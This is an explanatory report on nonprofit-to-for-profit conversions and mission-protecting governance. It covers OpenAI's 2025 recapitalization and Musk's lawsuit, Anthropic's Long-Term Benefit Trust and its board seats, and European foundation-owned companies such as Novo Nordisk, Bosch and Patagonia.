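In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its right to the company's largest profits for shares. American law allows such trades but treats everything a charity owns as permanently committed to charitable purposes. A charity can sell a hospital, an insurer or an AI laboratory to investors if it gets fair value and uses the proceeds for charity, usually for a purpose close to the original one.

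### How a conversion works

People use "conversion" for almost any transaction that transfers a nonprofit's business to investors. The nonprofit may become a for-profit company and pay the value of its assets to a new charity, or it may sell the business and continue as a grantmaking foundation.

In either case the directors normally have to tell the state attorney general first. California requires 20 days' notice before a nonprofit sells all or substantially all of its assets, and the sale of a nonprofit hospital also needs the attorney general's consent. An appraiser values the business from its expected profits, the prices of similar companies and any bids. The new owners then pay that amount to the charity or its successor, in cash, debt or shares. The state can attach conditions, such as requiring the successor's directors to be independent of the company or requiring a hospital to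 keep treating poor patients.

Most disputes are about the valuation of the charity's assets, because the people selling them don't own them. Directors who accept too little lose nothing themselves, and executives who will own shares in the new company gain from a low price.

Control of a company is also worth money, separately from a share of its profits. In takeovers, buyers commonly pay 20 to 40 per cent above the market price, because control lets them replace the directors, change the strategy or sell the business. If a charity controls a company whose other investors have little say, that extra value belongs to the charity. OpenAI was raising money in early 2025 at a reported valuation of $340 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. A 20 per cent premium on that would be $68 billion, even if the charity had no claim on profits. This is a rough guide, since a buyer who had to keep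 serving the mission would pay less.

For some charities, no price can make up for losing control of a company. A foundation with $68 billion can pay for a great deal of safety research, but it cannot stop a company it no longer controls from releasing a dangerous model. If a charity's purpose is to steer a technology, its directors have to decide whether selling control serves that purpose before they discuss the price.

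### The health-care conversions

Most American experience with conversions comes from health insurance. In the 1980s and 1990s many nonprofit insurers and health maintenance organizations (insurers that also organize their members' care) became for-profit companies, and regulators were slow to notice how much the insurers were worth.

Health Net, a large Californian health maintenance organization, converted to a for-profit company in 1992. Critics thought management's valuation was far too low, and a rival, QualMed, had tried to buy the business. The state eventually required that a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, receive $300 million and 80 per cent of the shares in Health Net's new parent. Executives bought the other 20 per cent for about $1.5 million, and by 1996 their shares were worth roughly $315 million.

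The executives' shares were cheap partly because the company started out owing the foundation $300 million, so its owners would profit only if it grew. But the shares' value rose about 200-fold in four years, which suggests that even the higher valuation was too low. The foundation was largely protected from this mistake because it had also received four times as many shares as the executives. If it had taken only the $300 million, the executives and later investors would have kept the whole increase.

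In 1993 the nonprofit Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity, because the nonprofit still existed and still controlled WellPoint. Legislators and consumer groups objected that a charity's business was now making money for investors. After long negotiations with the state, Blue Cross handed over its full value, more than $3 billion, which endowed the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation in 1996.

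OpenAI's critics cited these conversions in 2025. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the comparison "misses the mark", because its nonprofit was not converting and the health cases relied on a statute that covers only health facilities. The statute does not apply to OpenAI, but California did not pass it until 1996, and regulators had dealt with Health Net and Blue Cross using their existing powers over health plans. Blue Cross, like OpenAI, had said it was not converting. The regulators paid more attention to who would profit from the business than to what the company called the transaction.

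### Two sales that failed

CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland and its neighbours, agreed in 2001 to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, later raised to $1.37 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the deal in March 2003. He found that the board had not shown that the price was fair, had handled a rival bidder badly, and had paid too little attention to its nonprofit mission. Executives stood to receive tens of millions of dollars in bonuses and severance if the sale went through. The state legislature then passed a law that replaced much of the board and spelled out the insurer's public duties.

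In the other case, the sale price was a minor issue. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed in November 2019 to sell the organization that runs the .org domain to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. About ten million websites, many of them run by charities, had .org addresses. Ethos promised to limit price increases for eight years and to set up a council to protect free expression. But a contract required the consent of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, and ICANN refused in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. ICANN objected that the .org registry would have to serve investors instead of the public and would take on $360 million of debt that would not benefit its users.

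In these cases, regulators raised the price or refused the deal when the people negotiating for the charity stood to gain from it, or when somebody else appeared willing to pay more. A competing offer is especially useful to a regulator, who otherwise has only the appraisers' estimates. The .org sale failed because ICANN did not believe that the buyer's promises would preserve the function the charity was selling. ICANN could also refuse on its own authority, whereas an attorney general who opposes a sale may have to persuade a judge.

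### OpenAI's plan and its reversal

OpenAI had considered ending nonprofit control well before ChatGPT's release. In February 2022, Altman sent Microsoft plans for a restructuring, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control, according to the court's findings in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The stated reason was "private benefit risk", the risk that a charity endangers its tax exemption by appearing to serve private parties.

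In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan of this kind. A PBC would run the business, and a separate nonprofit would hold shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on which recent valuation of OpenAI is used. The nonprofit would have given up control and its right to profits above the investors' caps.

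In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. The bid is questionable evidence of what those assets were worth. Musk owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped its for-profit plan. OpenAI called the bid a "sham". A bidder who expects to be rejected can offer any amount, though Musk did run some risk that the board would accept.

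Even a hostile bid makes a lower price harder to defend. The directors did not have to sell to Musk, and they could reasonably think his ownership would be bad for the mission. But they would have struggled to explain why a charity should give up control for $30 billion when someone had offered more than three times that. Regulators could also have asked the company's appraisers to account for the difference.

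In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI says its board made the decision after consulting both offices and civic leaders. The decision also made Musk's bid a less useful measure of the price, because the nonprofit was no longer selling what he had offered to buy.

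Delaware's attorney general began her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. An adviser that answered to the state was valuable because OpenAI's directors would be running both the charity and the company negotiating with it. She did not object to the final terms, but neither her office nor California's has published a valuation.

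### Was the charity fairly paid?

The Foundation received the warrant and a 26 per cent stake in the PBC, worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization. Microsoft got about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors got the rest.

On paper this is far better than the original plan, and it compares reasonably well with Musk's bid. At the early 2025 valuation of $340 billion, a 26 per cent stake would have been worth about $88 billion, slightly less than he offered, but the Foundation kept control and got the warrant. Delaware also secured access for the Foundation to the PBC's research, models and other technology, which has some value for a charity with this mission, although nobody has estimated how much.

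OpenAI's defenders point out that the nonprofit would own very little if investors had never put money into the business. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that law professors who testified at Musk's trial saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and that the court heard it had created around $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. This is a good argument against relying on donations, but a weak defense of the price the nonprofit received for its rights in the business. The nonprofit already owned those rights, and the directors had to get fair value for them however much the business had grown.

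The critics' argument is mainly about what the nonprofit gave up. According to Not For Private Gain, which relied on reports from 2023, the nonprofit's ordinary equity had been only about 2 per cent, so nearly everything it contributed to the exchange was its claim on profits above the caps. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge whether the 26 per cent stake and warrant the nonprofit received were worth as much.

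The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, a right that is hard to price. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded it, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI commercially. After the recapitalization, AGI was no longer reserved for the nonprofit or excluded from Microsoft's licence. The coalition considers this a serious loss but concedes that OpenAI could hardly have kept such a right and also sold shares to the public.

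The same question applies to an earlier exchange in 2019. According to FindLaw, the nonprofit moved substantially all of its intellectual property and all of its employees to the new for-profit entity. OpenAI says that in return the nonprofit received a capped stake equal to the fair market value of those assets, as set by an independent valuation, and a claim to the residual profits. But the residual claim would yield nothing until payouts passed $250 billion. An appraiser in 2019 could reasonably have thought that unlikely, and would have put a very low value on a research laboratory with no product.

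The percentages that charities received in other conversions are a poor benchmark for the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent. Blue Cross of California had sold outside investors only about a fifth of WellPoint, so most of the business's value still belonged to the nonprofit, whereas OpenAI's investors had put in billions of dollars and held contractual claims. Health Net is more useful as a precedent for taking stock instead of cash. If OpenAI's October 2025 valuation was too low, the Foundation has shared in the increase since. Its stock protects it less if OpenAI succeeds on the scale for which the caps on investors' returns existed.

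### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed again in federal court in August. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves by turning the charity into a business, and later accused Microsoft of helping them.

By April 2026, four of Musk's original 26 claims were due for trial against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. According to a filing by OpenAI (2026), the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already dismissed three claims that he made on the nonprofit's behalf, because he had no standing to represent it. California's attorney general had also refused him relator status, which lets a private person sue in the state's name. Musk therefore had to show that he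 had a right of his own as a donor.

A gift to a charity can create a charitable trust if the donor intends the money to serve a specific purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts: OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and declined to block the restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She added that the public interest justified an early trial.

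OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given up his interest by donating through intermediaries. The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. In her order, published by FindLaw, she traced donors' standing to a 1964 California Supreme Court decision that let people with a "special interest" in a trust sue alongside the attorney general. In a later case, a court let a donor who had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, sue when the university did not appoint a qualified surgeon. The judge's reasoning could help other donors who attach clear terms to their gifts, although a ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind other courts.

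Both sides had evidence about whether Musk's donations depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. Brockman gave a similar assurance, but that November he wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations came with no such condition, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm and tried to control it (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, CNN, 2026).

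Musk wanted more than $130 billion ($150 billion in other reports) paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone. After a three-week trial in Oakland and about 90 minutes of deliberation, a nine-person jury found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said that substantial evidence supported it.

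Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He therefore could not sue over a breach he knew or should have known about before August 2021. Musk testified that he did not grasp the full extent of the change until 2023. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk wrote publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. In a January order, however, the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the profit cap or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved.

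The jury decided the case on timing, so it never considered whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. The verdict is not an endorsement of the restructuring, but it did remove the threat that a court would undo it in this case. It also shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a conversion that happens in stages, because the time limit can start at an early step, years before anyone knows how much the charity will lose. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a claim but has not challenged the 2019 transfer.

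Musk promised to appeal. The day after the verdict, he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending and would otherwise delay an appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the docket published some time after 10 August, reports that the judge had not granted his request and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that the appeal xAI filed that summer is in a separate trade secrets case. If Musk appeals and persuades the higher court that he sued in time, he will still have to prove that his gifts created a trust.

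## Purpose trusts that elect directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI spent nearly a year discussing its restructuring with two attorneys general because a charity held the rights that investors wanted to change. Anthropic has no charity above it, so no attorney general supervises its mission in that way. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which owns a single share in the company and uses it to elect directors. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which holds property for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries.

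### Trusts without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. English judges, whose rules the American states inherited, refused to uphold most trusts that lacked such people, because nobody could enforce the trustee's duties. They upheld charitable trusts because the attorney general could sue on the public's behalf. They also tolerated a few trusts for the care of graves or pets.

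Delaware's legislature has largely removed this obstacle. Section 3556 of the state's trust code allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose, provided that the purpose is achievable. The document that creates the trust can name the people who may enforce it, and if it names nobody, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. Delaware has also abolished the time limit on trusts that hold shares, so a purpose trust can keep a company's voting stock indefinitely. (The clothing company Patagonia has a purpose trust too.)

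In return for tax exemptions, a charity must pursue purposes the law recognizes as charitable, keep its income out of private hands and report to the authorities. A purpose trust gives up the exemptions and avoids most of these obligations. Anthropic's trust would fit awkwardly into charity law anyway, because the trustees' job is to see that the company combines its mission with making a profit.

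Under its terms, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Anthropic's outside lawyers disclosed this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the provision and treats its meaning as unclear.

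The provision offers little protection against trustees who do nothing. If the trustees never used their powers, Anthropic's management would be well placed to sue them but would have almost no reason to. Large shareholders could sue, but the trust's purpose includes their returns as well as the mission, so they could just as easily complain that the trustees had been too cautious about safety. The public, whom the mission is supposed to benefit, has no known right to enforce the trust.

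### The design of 2023

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC) when it created the trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, PBC status allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders or give them an incentive to act for the public. Bebchuk and Tallarita made much the same objection to companies' promises to serve stakeholders. Anthropic responded to these limits of PBC status by changing who elects the directors.

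The trust holds Class T stock, which pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. It originally had 1,000 of these shares, but Anthropic combined them into one in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post that analyses the company's charter. The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, based on dates and on how much money the company had raised, and was to cover a majority of the board by 2027 at the latest.

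Anthropic chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and have no financial stake in how the company performs. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, published when the plan became public in July 2023, called it remarkable that the founders were giving up control of their board to them. According to Anthropic, the trustees also advise the board and executives on the benefits and risks of AI.

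The charter requires the company to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a sale of most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object, but loops found no right to veto these actions and assumes the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. That may refer to its directors' votes or to rights in the trust's undisclosed agreements.

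### Who fills the seven seats

Reports on Anthropic's November 2026 listing differ on whether the trust controls the board. Reuters, carried by KSL, reported that the trust would control a majority of the seats. The Associated Press, carried by Boston 25 News, reported that the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board, four of seven directors. The trust elects three of them alone. It also nominates the fourth, but it can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the Associated Press expects the founders to control. The filing's cover page says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors.

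| Seats | Who elects and removes the director | Who held the seat in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| One | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | Vacant |
| Three | Founders and ordinary shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1 per cent of the votes | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |

The names come from loops's list of the board shortly before the listing, when the trust had four seats, common shareholders two and preferred shareholders one. Matching the names to the new seats involves some inference. In particular, Razavi was the preferred shareholders' director, and the founders can now decide who holds her seat.

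The trust can therefore stop the founders from choosing a majority of the board, and the founders can probably stop the trust from doing the same. The deciding vote belongs to a director whom both sides must accept. This is a real limit on the founders, but a weaker one than the usual description of a trust that elects most of the board suggests.

Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that can reject the trust's choice for the seventh seat.

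The board will change again after most of the founders have left and their special share has expired. Reuters reported that it will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down a hostile buyer. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### Ties and the chief executive

An empty seventh seat leaves six directors, who can split evenly. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Nobody has confirmed whether this rule is in the charter that took effect at the listing.

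Suppose the trust's three directors want to delay a profitable model for three months of testing and the other three want to release it. Under the old rule, Dario Amodei would decide. Without that rule, the motion to delay would fail and management could release the model. Either way, the founders could get a fairly good outcome by leaving the seventh seat empty. The nominating committee could keep it empty by rejecting each person the trust proposed. Its members would have to act in good faith, but the business judgment rule would make a rejection hard to challenge.

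The trust cannot dismiss Amodei as chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out; only the board can. The trustees can't give orders to their three directors, who owe their duties to the company, so they would first have to persuade all three or replace any who disagreed. If all seven directors attended, they would also need a fourth vote, either from a director the founders can remove or from the remaining director, whom the trust cannot remove alone.

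Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board if they disagreed with its decisions. OpenAI's board had much more direct power, which it used to dismiss Altman in 2023. But Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did after the dismissal.

### The record since 2023

The first director the trust appointed was Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, who joined the board in May 2024. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, but loops infers that the trust did, because the other seats were taken. In April, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

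Narasimhan's appointment meant the trust had chosen four of seven directors, about a year before the final deadline. It is less clear whether the trust met the earlier milestones. According to 2024 press reports, it was expected to gain the right to fill a third seat on the five-member board that November. If it did, it could have elected a majority about 17 months earlier than it did. The delay would then have been the trustees' own choice, which they have not explained.

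The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The trust, which exists to elect directors, had still not replaced him on 7 October, more than four months later. Anthropic confidentially filed its draft registration statement in June and amended its charter in September, so the trust had only half of the sitting directors while the company was preparing the founders' special share and settling who would control it. There is no evidence that the trust's directors opposed that share or that a fourth would have voted differently.

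The trustees may also have agreed to weaken their own position. loops's account of the pre-listing charter mentions no committee with a say over the trust's fourth director. If the listing introduced that committee's role, the trust probably had to consent, because Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that harm its rights. The trustees have given no public reason for accepting the change. They might have thought it harmless or received something undisclosed in return.

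Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving by October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both ran nonprofits, have also left.

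The newer trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Bernanke joined in July 2026 and Stubbs in October, which left one seat vacant.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had held the vacant seat. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He did not hold both posts at once, and nobody has shown that he favoured management as a trustee. Still, a rule against owning shares does little to keep trustees disinterested if they can move directly into a senior job at the company. A waiting period would help, but if the trust agreement has one, it evidently did not prevent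 this move.

No public record shows the trust opposing management. The most obvious occasion to do so was in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company's policy called for the board to consult the trust about such changes, but neither the trustees nor their directors are known to have objected. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that, the day before the listing, a coalition including Nobel laureates accused Anthropic of abandoning its safety promises and cited the same change.

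The trustees may have agreed with management, or they may have won concessions in private. Anthropic could make the second explanation more credible by describing a decision that the trust changed. Sworn testimony about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee describes two formal requests to delay models, but nothing comparable exists for the trust.

### The unpublished agreements

The trust's real power depends in large part on two contracts. The trust agreement sets out the trustees' duties and who can enforce them. The voting agreement is harder to assess because the charter mentions it without describing its terms, and loops warns that it could oblige the trust to vote for particular directors.

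Neither contract was public on 7 October 2026. US securities rules require companies to file many contracts of this kind, and loops hoped that Anthropic would publish both during the listing. Nobody has confirmed that Anthropic filed these two, and press coverage of the trust has relied on the description in the prospectus. That description contains much more than Anthropic had disclosed to investors before, including the special rule for the seventh seat, but as a summary it may leave out an exception that would matter in a dispute.

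The full text would also help readers assess the rules for overriding the trust. Anthropic said from the start that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

### Whether the trustees can hold the company to its mission

The best argument for the trust is that its members don't get richer when Anthropic does. Its share has no economic value and the trustees cannot sell it, so a bidder who offered shareholders twice the market price would have nothing to offer the trust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic warns investors that the trust's interests may differ from theirs and that issuing new stock will not reduce the trust's voting rights.

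Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they help to elect, so they can judge its members without judging themselves. The company claims in the prospectus that these arrangements give the trustees "sufficient independence" to ensure that it properly balances its mission and its investors' interests.

Self-selection also has advantages. Trustees chosen by shareholders would tend to want higher returns, and trustees chosen by the founders could hardly act as a check on them. But a small group that picks its own successors can drift from its purpose unnoticed, and one-year terms make it easy to drop a member who causes trouble. Management chose the first members, who matter a great deal in such a system.

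The trust's present members have less experience of AI safety research than its first ones. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it intends the trustees to have. Christiano had spent his career on the subject, whereas the four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Shah cited Stubbs's experience of leading large scientific projects, and Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence against prevailing opinion. These qualities are useful for selecting directors but less helpful for judging whether a model is safe to release, which is probably why thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

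*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) described the trust before the listing as controlling the board's membership. To use that power well, the trustees need to know when a director has failed, and they must learn most of this from the company. Shah and Fontaine both run other organizations, and Stubbs is a Harvard professor, so none of them can follow Anthropic's work full-time. The advance notice requirement covers some major transactions, but it is not known to cover safety tests that management cuts short or staff warnings that never reach the board.

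The board's safety and risk committee offers a partial remedy. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust appears to have chosen. They can question managers directly and see documents that the trustees might never think to request. How much of what they learn they may pass on to the trustees depends on confidentiality rules that Anthropic has not published.

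## Foundation-owned and steward-owned companies outside AI

Anthropic's trust elects directors and receives none of the profits. European founders have used similar arrangements since the nineteenth century, mostly by giving their companies to enterprise foundations, which own or control operating businesses. An enterprise foundation has no owners, so nobody can inherit or sell it, and its board must follow the charter the founder wrote. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, find it striking that so many successful companies answer to boards that choose their own members, when those members' pay doesn't depend on profits and nobody outside the board can remove them.

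Steward-ownership is a newer and broader term. *Steward Ownership* (Sanders and Neitzel, 2025) defines it as control by stewards who have no claim to the company's profit. EU countries have no special legal form for it, according to Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership*, so founders build it from foundations, trusts and different classes of shares. Some founders also give an outside foundation a veto share, which can block a sale of the company.

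### How votes and money come apart

In most of these companies, one holder has most of the votes and others own most of the capital.

| Company | Holder | Share of votes | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% | about 28% |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | 93% | almost none |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Stiftung (charity) | none | 94% |
| Carl Zeiss | Carl Zeiss Foundation | 100% | 100% |
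| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 100% | 2% |
| Patagonia | Holdfast Collective (nonprofit) | none | 98% |

Public shareholders own most of the capital of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, but they cannot outvote the foundation that controls it. The foundation also collects dividends, so it has a financial interest in the decisions it makes.

The German engineering group Bosch avoids that conflict with two bodies. The percentages in the table are from Bosch (2026); the Bosch family has the other 7 per cent of the votes. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that the charity transferred its votes to the Industrietreuhand, a separate trust company, to keep philanthropy apart from business. This is probably the closest European match for Anthropic's trust, but the Industrietreuhand's task is much narrower. It is to safeguard Bosch's long-term existence and financial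 independence, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to look after humanity's interests as well as the company's.

Carl Zeiss, the German optics group, hardly separates voting rights from rights to profits, because a foundation is its sole shareholder. The foundation's statute rules out selling the shares. The protection comes from the foundation having nobody to enrich. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) describes the foundation using its proceeds to meet the group's capital needs, share surpluses with employees, and support research and community projects.

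Yvon Chouinard's family gave away the clothing company Patagonia in 2022. A purpose trust received all the voting stock, which is 2 per cent of the equity, and a nonprofit that funds climate work received the other 98 per cent, according to *AI Governance*, an article by the investment firm Variant. Family members still oversee the nonprofit. The arrangement is only four years old, and no hostile bid or severe loss is known to have tested it.

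### What the Danish research shows

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for researchers to compare them statistically with others. The main study, *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), followed 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish limited companies, and separately with large firms and with family firms.

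Foundation-owned firms had an estimated 30 per cent chance of surviving past the age of 40, compared with 10 per cent for other firms. They also relied less on debt. Equity funded 52 per cent of their assets on average, compared with 42 per cent for other firms, and a gap of 11 percentage points remained after adjusting for size, industry and profitability. The gap with family firms was 6 points.

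Foundation-owned firms also lost fewer senior managers than firms in general, but only in good times. After a year of losses, this difference disappeared and they lost more managers than family firms did, so the foundations evidently cared about money.

The study's evidence on time horizons is weaker than its title suggests. An index of long-term behavior, which combined measures of investment, employment and financing, averaged 0.48 for foundation-owned firms and 0.46 for other firms. Most of the difference came from cautious financing. On the investment measures, foundation-owned firms were no different from family firms and scored lower than other large firms, although the data on research spending were poor.

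*Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform* (Thomsen, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that Danish foundation-owned firms are as profitable as comparable companies or slightly more so. German results are more mixed, and several studies found slower growth in sales. Schröder and Thomsen matched listed foundation-owned firms from around the world with others of similar size in the same industry, and found that the foundation-owned firms had higher profits relative to their assets and higher market valuations. This fits poorly with the standard economic prediction that managers will become lazy when no owner gets richer from their work.

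#### How much selection could explain

Founders don't usually give failing companies to foundations. Thomsen and colleagues point out that the gift often comes some 30 years after a company's founding, so businesses that failed earlier could not be counted as foundation-owned. They therefore also ran a comparison limited to firms that had reached 30. Of these, 80 per cent of the ordinary firms had disappeared by the age of 60, compared with 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones.

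That deals with early failures but not with other differences, such as size. The foundation-owned firms averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 for the others, and the survival estimates do not adjust for this. In a separate analysis that did adjust for size and profits, foundation-owned firms were less likely than firms in general to close or disappear in a merger, but not significantly less likely than family firms. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a committed owner of any kind. Part of the result also reflects foundations' reluctance to sell, because a merger can count as a failure to survive.

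Thomsen attributes some of the form's popularity in Denmark to the high taxes that once fell on private wealth. Founders who were avoiding tax need not have been unusually patient or principled, which weakens the version of the selection argument that relies on founders' character. But founders with large tax bills had mostly built successful companies, so selection could still plausibly account for a large part of the survival gap. Nobody has run anything like an experiment to determine how much.

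The funding also calls for some caution. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) discloses that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for the project.

#### Longevity is not fidelity

None of these figures measures whether a company kept to its purpose. This omission hardly matters for many Danish foundations, because their charters make preserving the company the main purpose, but it matters a great deal for an AI developer. OpenAI, for example, might do badly in a survival study if it kept its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI.

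The closest evidence on conduct comes from environmental and social ratings. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned firms in 28 countries scored about 8 percentage points higher than conventional ones. A working paper on the same research, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability International Evidence*, reports a weaker result, with foundation-owned firms scoring higher than matched family firms but no lower than investor-owned firms. These ratings also depend heavily on what companies disclose about themselves.

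A better-designed study, described in Thomsen's survey, used a 2002 change in Danish parental leave rules to compare foundation-owned firms with similar family firms. After the change, leave rose by between 1.3 and 2 weeks more at the foundation-owned firms. This suggests that employees found it easier to use their rights where a foundation was in charge. The result is evidence about behavior, but employees taking more leave is very different from a company giving up a product for the sake of its mission.

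### Two tests of the owner's power

By the autumn of 2025, Novo Nordisk had appointed a new chief executive to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy. Its board wanted to add a few directors and otherwise keep its membership stable, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted much larger changes. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board acknowledged that the foundation controlled a majority of the votes and said it would call a shareholders' meeting.

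Novo Nordisk (2025) reported that chair Helge Lund and six other directors stepped down at that meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chaired the foundation. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and a Californian teachers' pension fund voted against, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. The foundation held 77 per cent of the votes, so it did not need the support of either fund.

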